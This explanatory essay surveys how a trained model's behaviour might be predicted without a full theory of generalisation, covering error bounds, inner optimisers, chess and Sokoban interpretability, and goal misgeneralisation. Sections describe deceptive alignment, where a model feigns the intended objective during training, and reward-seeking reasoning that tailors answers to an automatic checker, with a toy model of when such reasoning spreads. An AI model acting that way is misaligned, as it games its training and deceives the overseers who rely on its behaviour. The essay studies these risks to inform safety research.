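# Predicting what a trained model will do without a full theory of generalisation

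## What a theory of generalisation would supply, and what a partial prediction is

Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Almost all use of a model involves such inputs, since users rarely type a sentence that appeared word for word in training. Nobody can yet work out, from the training data and method alone, how a large neural network will behave in situations unlike those in its training data. Developers still have to choose data, rewards and safety checks before each training run, which may cost millions of dollars. They rely on partial predictions, which are claims of limited scope based on earlier experiments, comparisons with evolution and breeding, or arguments about what training tends to favour. How far these predictions can guide developers' choices is an open question.

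### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units carries a number, its weight, and the weights together determine which output follows from which input. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The standard algorithm is gradient descent. It requires a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs on the training data are poor. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the algorithm then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

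new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times, usually on a small random batch of examples. The formula does not involve any input outside the training data.

Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on a smaller set of examples or with a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such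 as whether a program passes its tests. The difference between the two methods matters for prediction because developers can read a supervised dataset before training starts, while much of the training material in RL does not exist until the model generates it.

### Three points and two rules

Suppose the training data consist of the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The rule y = x fits them exactly, and so does y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at all three inputs. At input 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. The three points don't determine which is right. A fourth point would leave the same problem at other inputs, because for any finite set of inputs it is easy to write another product that is zero at all of them.

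Something besides the training data must therefore determine which solution a training method reaches among the many that fit. This is called inductive bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with polynomials. He adds a penalty to the loss based on the squared coefficient of each power of x, with higher powers weighted more heavily. If the weight doubles with each power, the penalty is 2 for the straight line above and 476 for the cubic, so a method that minimises misfit plus penalty will favour the line over the cubic. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because the cubic remains possible, and enough data lying on it would pull training towards it.

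Somebody wrote down the bias in the toy case, but a neural network's bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the details of the optimiser, and there is no general description of it. Many researchers believe that deep networks lean towards simple functions, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list a precise definition of "simple" as an open problem and note that exact results exist only in very specific settings.

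### What a full theory would deliver

Simon and colleagues name four ingredients of such a theory: the architecture, the data, the task (meaning the loss) and the learning rule, including the starting weights. Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight at every step of training. With a full theory, a developer could use these ingredients to predict the trained network's output on any input, however unlike the training data. The developer could then compare two datasets by calculation, without training a network on either, and in the three-point example could work out the answer at input 4 before anyone ran the training.

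Even Simon and colleagues, who think a theory is on its way, aim for less than this. They expect it to cover coarse averages and say it should not try to describe everything. They hope it will eventually supply predictive tools for designing datasets, but for now they call understanding of the field "primitive" and say theory plays little part in daily practice. Under scaling laws, for example, a model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its computing budget. Engineers fit the curves to small runs and extend them to large ones, but nobody can reliably derive the exponents from first principles in realistic settings.

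Developers also usually want to know more about a model than whether its loss is low. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compare AI development to industrial chemistry, except that AI developers can aim for a given loss without knowing in advance the exact properties of the model they will get. The paper calls for a theory that connects patterns in the data to the structures that form inside the network, and those structures to behaviour in new contexts.

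They do have a fragment of it, from a body of mathematics called singular learning theory. For Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning, each candidate solution has a score of roughly

n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, λ measures how complex the solution is, and the lowest score wins. A crude, simple solution can thus beat an accurate, complex one as long as data are scarce. If the crude solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 10 lower, these two terms alone put it ahead until n reaches about 9,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the crude solution may be the one with the wrong values. The formula is suggestive, but gradient descent does not necessarily land where Bayesian inference would, and to measure λ one needs the candidate solution in hand.

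### Why error bounds fall short

An older theory has a narrower aim, and achieves it for simpler models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains it for non-specialists. The theory concerns the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its true error rate, the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. The central theorem is that if the class of functions the model could represent has limited capacity, which roughly means a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data the gap is very probably small for every function in the class at once. This guarantee is available before training and requires no knowledge of the source except that the training and new examples are drawn from it independently.

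Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little this gives for deep networks. They randomised every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

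The gap was therefore about 90 percentage points in one CIFAR10 run and 14 in the other, although the architecture, size and optimiser were the same. A bound that depends only on those three things must hold for both runs, so it must allow for a gap of 90 points, which makes it useless for the network trained on the true labels. Such a bound is called "vacuous". *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds for deep networks often exceed an error rate of 100%.

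Wilson replies that other frameworks, also decades old, handle these cases well. They look at the particular function that training returned and leave aside everything else the network could have represented. For error rates, one such bound reads

true error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P + log 1/δ) / 2n)

where P is the weight that one gave to this function before seeing the data, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If P is larger for functions with short descriptions, a network that compresses into a small file gets a tight bound. A network that has memorised random labels does not, because its file cannot shrink below the information in those labels. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, have taken this approach to RL fine-tuning of language models with billions of weights. They compressed the change that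 fine-tuning makes, on average 14,796 times more than ordinary methods allow, and obtained guaranteed accuracies within 6–11% of the measured ones in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

This is real progress, but it comes too late for someone choosing training data, because the calculation needs the trained network's score and compressed size. It also covers only new prompts from the training source. For prompts from a different source, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from that source, which means measuring the behaviour rather than predicting it. Researchers also dispute what such results explain. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent appeals to the simplicity of individual networks rely on a theorem about simple classes, which does not apply to individual networks. The bound above is a theorem about individual functions, but it holds for any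 choice of P, including choices that favour complicated functions. One must still assume separately that short descriptions suit real data and that gradient descent finds them.

### What a low test loss leaves open

Test loss is an average over inputs from the same source as the training data. What a model does with an input that never occurs in that source doesn't affect the loss. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are called "out of distribution".

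In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules. The first is that the a's and b's are equal in number, and the second is that no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule. A continuation can still satisfy the first rule by evening up the count, but the training data gives no evidence about whether it should. The model's continuations followed the first rule in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other versions, one trained with helpful extra data and one with poisoned data, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these openings. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. They had expected the rule to carry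 over to some extent, but had to measure how often it did.

The same thing happens at full scale. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained sets of models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In every application, models with matching held-out scores performed differently on tests designed to resemble practical use. Harder test conditions alone would not explain this, because they would have made all the models worse together. Unless a forecaster can also predict the effect of each seed, a forecast of such behaviour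 from the data and the architecture can at best give a range of outcomes.

### Partial predictions and their grades

A partial prediction is a claim made before training about the direction, rank or rough size of some behaviour, without a full account of why it arises. The weakest kind gives only a direction, such as that adding certain examples will make the model flatter its users less. Reizinger and colleagues had a prediction of this kind before they ran their experiment.

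A ranking puts several possible training runs in order, and developers already depend on rankings when they pick pretraining data. *DataDecide* (2025) tested the usual shortcut, which is to train small models on each candidate dataset and assume that the order will hold for a larger model, in this case one with a billion parameters. It measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that the small models put in the right order. Twenty-five datasets make 300 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% would leave 60 pairs in the wrong order. For the same amount of compute, eight methods that fitted scaling curves gave no better decisions than ranking small models of a single size. Small models often score near chance on the benchmarks, so *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for other measurements on small models that would predict the order. Neither paper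 requires a theory of why one dataset is better than another.

The next grade above ranking is a prediction of size, such as that the loss will be 2.1 or that the model will flatter its users in 4% of answers. The highest grade adds a stated uncertainty, such as a 90% probability that the rate will fall between 2% and 7%. Developers need to know the uncertainty because runs that differ only in their seed can turn out differently. The higher grades contain the lower ones, but not the reverse. Forecasts of size for every candidate also rank them, and a ranking that includes the unmodified model gives a direction for each of the others.

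Each grade can apply to capability, which is what a model is able to do, or to propensity, which is what it tends to do. The forecasts about pretraining data concern capability. A model may be able to write malicious code but almost never do so, and fine-tuning might change how often it does without changing whether it can. Capability seems easier to predict, because benchmarks have right answers and developers have long records of runs at different sizes. Propensities often show up in situations that the training data don't cover, where the model's behaviour depends on inductive bias. The theory that Simon and colleagues foresee is also furthest from propensities, since they place a model's personality and goals at the level of psychology and their own work at the level of physics. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast whether a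 model will be honest.

Training choices differ in the grade of prediction they require. To pick the better of two datasets, a developer needs only a ranking. To decide whether to include a batch of corrective examples that takes almost no resources to add, the developer may need only the direction of its effect, but if the batch also makes the model less useful, they have to know roughly how much it helps. Deciding whether to start a run with no extra monitoring is harder, because it depends on the chance that some harmful behaviour will exceed a tolerable rate. For that, the developer needs an estimate of the rate with a stated uncertainty. Some researchers doubt that anything short of a theory of generalisation will be enough for the harder cases. Making progress on that dispute requires first working out which grade of prediction each training choice needs.

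## Inner optimisers: a prediction about what training builds

Training finds weights that score well on a loss or reward chosen by developers, but the trained network doesn't necessarily pursue that score. In 2019 five researchers argued that training would sometimes produce a network that runs its own search for ways to meet an objective nobody had specified. Such a network's behaviour out of distribution would depend on its own objective, so a forecast based on the reward alone could be badly wrong. The argument yields only the weakest grade of partial prediction, which is whether a given task, architecture or training method makes such networks more or less likely. Researchers have since examined the internals of several networks, and their findings bear on some steps of the argument much more than on others.

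### What counts as an inner optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through weights for a low loss. An inner optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues coined the name "mesa-optimiser" for such a model, from a Greek word for "below". They call the loss or reward that developers chose the "base objective", and the objective that the trained model uses in its own search the "mesa-objective".

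A model can behave well without being an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. The search happened earlier, when a person designed the cap. An image classifier with a low error rate usually doesn't search either. A thermostat is a harder case, because it holds a target temperature and compares it with the current one. But it then switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule, without generating several options and scoring them, so it is a controller and doesn't search. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move clearly does search.

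An observer often can't tell from a system's outputs whether it is an inner optimiser or a bundle of fixed heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the goal one would infer from a system's behaviour, and they point out that any object has one, even a brick. Out of distribution, a bundle of heuristics will probably fail haphazardly, whereas an inner optimiser can find new, effective ways to pursue whatever objective it has. Its abilities may then carry over while the intended goal does not.

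The line between optimisers and other models is unclear. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general, precise definition of an optimiser, and they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a model to pursue one goal consistently.

### The 2019 argument step by step

The argument starts from the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to build a search for it. In a varied environment, most situations are new, and a rule tuned in advance has to work for all of them. A search only has to find a good action for the situation at hand. Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model, in which the optimisation that benefits each situation is

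(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimisation that training can apply, N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, x is the amount of search the model does when it runs, and f(x) is the amount of optimisation training needs to build a model capable of that search. P, x and f(x) are measured in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of options. Suppose that each bit of run-time search takes 50 bits of training optimisation to build. With 10 situations, one more bit of search takes 5 bits of tuning away from each situation and gives 1 bit back, which is a net loss. With 1,000 situations, it takes away 0.05 bits and still gives back 1, which is a net gain. The loss and the gain are equal at 50 situations.

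The result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Where a heuristic from one situation also works in others, the effective N is smaller than the number of situations, and tuning stays competitive for longer. Hubinger and colleagues call the simplifications questionable.

Training tends to produce compact solutions, because a network of a given size can only store so much and because neural networks seem biased towards simple functions. Search can be a very compact solution. A model could get through one long maze by storing every turn, but that takes a long description. A general path-finding procedure is shorter and also solves every other maze. Pressure towards compactness could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

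Gradient descent must also be able to reach an inner optimiser by small steps that don't raise the loss much on the way. Half of a search procedure may be useless, in which case no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues call this requirement reachability. They expect it to matter a great deal but don't estimate it.

Finally, training selects a model by its outputs, so it can't distinguish between two inner objectives that lead to the same outputs on the training data. Both objectives fit the data, just as both rules fit the three points. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are blue in deployment and other things are red, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

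Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why the wrong objective might be more likely than the right one. Many objectives usually fit the training data, but developers intended only one, so some unintended objective will often be simpler. A proxy can also take less computation to pursue, because a model that directly values things that usually lead to reward doesn't have to work out each time why they do. They illustrate this with human evolution. In the variant that worries them most, deceptive alignment, the model understands the base objective and satisfies it during training only as a means to some other end.

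A developer can use the argument to judge which conditions make an inner optimiser more or less likely, but not by how much. Varied tasks, pressure towards short descriptions, large capacity, memory that persists between steps, and a need to model human beings should all make one more likely. Narrow tasks, a penalty on computing time, and a hand-coded search procedure should make one less likely. If an inner optimiser arises anyway, though, the time penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy that is quick to compute. The worrying conclusion follows only if all the argument's steps are correct.

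### Whether gradient descent can afford search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, is the most direct reply to the step from compactness to search. It objects that the usual measure of compactness ignores computing time. That measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the job. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which is impractical even for 20 items because they have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

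Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A neural network's architecture, by contrast, fixes how much computation each output gets. The essay gives an illustrative budget of 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any part of this budget used to generate and score candidates is unavailable for heuristics that map the situation directly to a good answer. Gradient descent favours weights that make the best use of the budget, and a shorter program has little or no advantage. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or a thermostat-like controller, than to a search.

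Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They thought most networks of their day would be collections of heuristics, since developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They also conjectured that the smallest possible circuit for a task can never be an inner optimiser. The disagreement is about which pressure is usually stronger.

The essay allows exceptions, such as a randomised maze. It has few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so search is at little disadvantage to the alternatives and could win because it is simpler. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had argued for inner search, replied that the essay defines search too narrowly. He counts any procedure that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, and considers checking candidates one by one only the crudest form. A person solving a hard problem mostly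 thinks about subproblems and analogies, and may evaluate only a few dozen complete options. The essay's author agrees that people reason this way but would not call it very search-like.

The dispute is partly about what counts as search, and the answer affects predictions. If efficient general problem-solving counts, the compute objection is much weaker, and the concern about a mistaken objective remains. If only evaluating many candidates counts, the objection is much stronger for a single pass through a network. It is weaker for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because they can use more computation on harder problems and the text already written serves as memory, which is one of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour inner optimisers.

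In the discussion under the essay, its author also made a testable forecast about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero combines a hand-written tree search with a policy network, which proposes moves after processing the position once. The author expected that the policy network alone would not perform search, but was unsure because training fits the network to the results of a search.

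### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some of the earliest evidence of learned optimisation comes from in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied this using linear regression. The input contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … followed by a new x, and the network predicts the matching y.

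The link to gradient descent is a short piece of algebra. Take the rule y = w·x, start from w = 0, and make one step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error. The step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the new input is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction at x = 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets one position use information from others, computes a sum of the same form, adding a value from every earlier position weighted by that position's similarity to the current one. If the value is ηyᵢ and the similarity is xᵢ · x, the layer's output is exactly the prediction after one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained layers of this kind came very close to this construction.

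The result supports the claims that gradient descent can find an optimisation procedure and that such a procedure can be built from very few components. It provides little evidence about the other steps, because the researchers trained small networks on a task for which regression is the obvious solution, and the inner objective, low squared error, matches the training objective. A single gradient step also produces only one candidate and doesn't compare it with any others, so it is hardly a search in the stricter sense.

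### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which was not built for research on inner optimisers. It is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, and its design is similar to AlphaZero's. They removed the external tree search and studied only the policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. This network takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

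The network has separate internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for where it stores information about a move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning line and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not, because heuristics alone seemed least likely to solve these. In one example, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting each side's turn as a move.

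Their main method is activation patching. They ran the network on the original puzzle and on a version with a small change that alters the best move, copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first, and measured how much the probability of the right move fell. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. When they excluded that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

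Two further tests support this. One component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million numbers of its type, to zero, and the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict the third move's destination. It was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

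This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. But the puzzles are a biased sample, because Jenner and colleagues selected positions that favour look-ahead and that the network solves correctly. They don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as an optimiser must by definition.

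*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network compares alternative lines of play. Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave about equal probability. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as expected if the network's choice depends on where both lines lead. Cruz also found signs that the network represents the fifth and seventh moves of a line, with the seventh near the limit of its look-ahead. Some components seem to perform the same function whether a pattern of squares occurs early or late in the line, and others respond mainly to positions that lead to checkmate. Cruz could not rule out that all this is sophisticated pattern matching, and two lines are far fewer than the thousands that a conventional engine examines.

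The essay's forecast thus looks doubtful under Wentworth's definition of search but may still hold under the essay's own. Leela's training also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because its developers trained this network on moves that an earlier version had chosen with the help of tree search. Hubinger and colleagues expected a hand-written search to reduce the pressure for an inner one, but training Leela to reproduce the output of such a search may well have increased that pressure.

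A later study shows that knowing the look-ahead exists helps a forecaster little. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In many puzzles, the network had the winning move at a middle layer but switched to a different move by the final output. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same filters. About half of the puzzles that end in checkmate needed only one step of look-ahead.

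The look-ahead was working in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching and probing tests on them and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The part of the network that estimates the chance of winning preferred the right move in 97.0% of cases. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for cautious play. When they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The change also made it fail on some puzzles it had solved before, but the share it solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

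The reward did not cause the mistakes either. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that generates Leela's training targets and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Such positions were probably absent from training, and a habit that works well in ordinary games carried over to them. Someone who knew the training target and had also found the look-ahead circuit would still have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the correct move. In the 2019 argument, the inner objective determines behaviour out of distribution. Leela's output comes from both a search-like process and a set of habits, and on thousands of puzzles the habits outweigh the search.

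### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The game is close to the kind of domain, with few shortcuts, that was treated as an exception to the compute objection. The agents researchers have studied most closely come from a family called DRC. They are recurrent, carrying activations from one step to the next, and they repeat the same layers several times before each move. Researchers train them with model-free RL, without giving the network a separate model of how the game responds to moves.

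Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, such as the direction in which a box will next leave the square, if one ever does. They then trained linear probes with only 160 weights to read these facts from the activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the information came from the agent's own computation.

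The plans that the probes revealed grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, which resembles a known method called bidirectional search. In one example, the agent first planned a short route for a box, but the route was blocked, so the agent replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's behaviour by altering its internal plan. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to do better with extra thinking time.

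In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. The agent's hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Small sets of weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path, erasing the steps that led to a dead end. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

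To test this reading, the researchers deleted the information that channels carry over from earlier steps. Deleting it in the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Deleting it in just 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%. Editing the channels for boxes and the player also changed the agent's action in 88.1% of attempts.

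Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to change how the agent generalises. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps long paths stable, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. This is a small case of predicting out-of-distribution behaviour from an understanding of the algorithm, although they needed the trained network to do it. They found similar structures in four other agents trained from different random seeds.

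The Sokoban agents come nearer to the 2019 definition than any of the other networks. They build alternative plans, discard bad ones and act on the result. They also meet several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed, including memory between steps, repeated computation and a different maze in every level. The findings support the claims that suitable tasks favour search and that gradient descent can produce it. They do not show how far this extends beyond such tasks, and the researchers have not isolated an explicit score by which the agents rank whole plans. The agents push boxes onto targets, so their goal is also the intended one, as far as anyone has shown.

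### Learning the wrong goal

The best-known evidence on mistaken goals comes from a simpler experiment. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past pits and monsters. The agents got a reward for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

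In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward, so nothing in the data distinguished them. CoinRun is thus a working version of the red doors example, and it supports the last step of the 2019 argument, that a competent agent can pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The failure became less common when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, which fits the view that varied training data narrow down the goal.

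The CoinRun experiment didn't show that the agent performs any search. A habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would explain the same behaviour, and "get to the end" may be only its behavioural objective. The evidence for something like a search therefore comes from the chess and Sokoban networks, which have roughly the right goal, and the evidence for a wrong goal comes from the CoinRun agents. Fully confirming the argument would require finding both in one network, along with evidence that the search serves the wrong goal.

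In CoinRun, anyone who noticed that the coin never moved during training could have predicted that the agent might learn the wrong goal, and moving the coin was an easy remedy. But the researchers had to measure how often the agent would run past the coin. A developer who trains a language model faces the same difficulty with many features that occur together in the training data, most of which nobody has listed.

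### When RL might favour reasoning about reward

When RL reinforces a language model's output, it also reinforces any reasoning that led to it. This could spread reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward and then acts on that reasoning. For example, a model might work out what an automatic check will accept and write its answer to suit. Reward-seeking would be an unusual inner objective because the model would be pursuing reward itself. It need not arise, because a model can learn to do what earns reward without representing the idea of reward.

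However, researchers who studied how to train models against scheming have recorded reward-seeking reasoning that emerged without anyone inducing it. We can't tell from these cases whether RL tends to produce such reasoning or whether it came from a peculiarity of one training run. A toy model from 2026 is an attempt to state the conditions under which to expect it.

The model sorts every attempt at a task into reward-seeking and ordinary. Let p be the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking, s the expected reward when it is, and l the expected reward when it is not. The expected reward is then

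R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. It is convenient to let training act on their logits, where the logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)). One can derive the dynamics by assuming gradient ascent on R, so that each logit rises at a rate equal to the derivative of R with respect to it. With equal learning rates this gives

- for the logit of p: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for the logit of s: p·s(1 − s)
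- for the logit of l: (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

Suppose the model starts with p = 0.01, s = 0.7 and l = 0.5, so reward-seeking works better but is rare. The logits of p and s each rise at a rate of about 0.002. The logit of l rises at about 0.25, roughly 125 times as fast, because 99% of attempts are ordinary and nearly all the practice goes into ordinary skill. After about 3.6 units of time, l catches up with s, while p has risen only from 1% to about 1.003%. From then on reward-seeking has no advantage, and p starts to fall. In a single environment with these numbers, a large initial advantage for reward-seeking therefore barely makes it more common.

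Many environments can reverse this. Assume that there are N of them, all with the same starting values, and that a lesson from one may carry over to the rest. A habit such as asking what the grader wants could be useful everywhere. Skill at one particular task might not help with any other. If the tendency to seek reward carries over fully and the two kinds of skill don't carry over at all, every environment adds to the same tendency, and the rate for p becomes

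N·p(1 − p)(s − l)

while the rate for l is unchanged. With 125 environments the two rates are equal at the start, but ordinary skill still wins, because it closes the gap before p has grown much. Solving the equations numerically puts the turning point at roughly 280 environments. Above that number p passes 50% while the gap is still open, and reward-seeking takes over. The threshold depends on how common reward-seeking is at the outset. With p = 0.001 in place of 0.01, it is about ten times as high.

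This argument has the same structure as the 2019 toy model. In both, varied training gives an advantage to whatever works in every situation over whatever must be learned separately for each one. The argument also implies that reward-seeking should become more likely as developers add environments, provided that it starts with an advantage and carries over better than ordinary skill. A simulation showed the same general pattern when environments differed and lessons carried over better between similar ones.

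Both provisos could easily fail. Arithmetic and careful reading are useful across many tasks and involve no thought about reward. If such ordinary skills carry over between tasks as well as reward-seeking does, N multiplies both rates, so the ratio stays at 125 to 1 and variety changes only the speed. The advantage of reward-seeking may also be small or negative, particularly where the reward is hard to guess or developers penalise long reasoning. In the example above, a penalty 0.2 larger for reward-seeking attempts than for ordinary ones would remove the advantage from the start.

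Other assumptions keep the mathematics simple: each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, one number captures the whole tendency, lessons from different environments add linearly, and gains in ordinary skill don't help reward-seeking attempts. But a model that has become better at programming would presumably also be better at writing programs to satisfy a checker, so dropping the last assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to prevail. Real RL also learns from a limited sample of attempts, and if reward-seeking is very rare, a run may contain too few examples to reinforce.

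Nobody has measured these quantities in a large training run, so the threshold of 280 is an illustration, not a forecast. A fair test would start with small language models, where researchers can set the initial share of reward-seeking, its advantage and the degree of carry-over, then check whether the growth of reward-seeking follows the equations. If it did, developers could try to measure the same quantities before a larger run and predict at least whether reward-seeking will grow or shrink.

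## What natural selection can and cannot predict about training

Natural selection is the best-known optimisation process to have produced minds with goals of their own. It favoured genes only for how well they spread, yet people care about music and friendship, and many use contraception. If training resembles natural selection, a model might also pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate how an inner optimiser could acquire such a goal. Other writers go further and use the comparison to forecast how advanced AI will turn out. How far it supports such forecasts depends on why human goals diverged from what selection favoured and whether the same cause is present in training.

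### The argument from human evolution

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Over many generations, selection kept the genes that raised fitness in our ancestors' environments. These genes built brains with drives that usually led to survival and children, such as a liking for sweet food, rather than a desire to maximise fitness itself. After people invented sucralose, an artificial sweetener, they could enjoy sweetness without the calories that had made the liking useful. Training likewise keeps changes that improve a score, whatever goes on inside the model. A trained model may therefore pursue things that accompanied a high score in training, and keep pursuing them where they no longer lead to one.

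Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, devote a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to this argument, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They expect an AI's training to be linked to its eventual goals in complicated ways that engineers can't predict. Soares had already forecast in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that AI systems would care about correlates of the training signal "in weird and specific ways". He compared this to people's taste for ice cream, which they like frozen but not melted.

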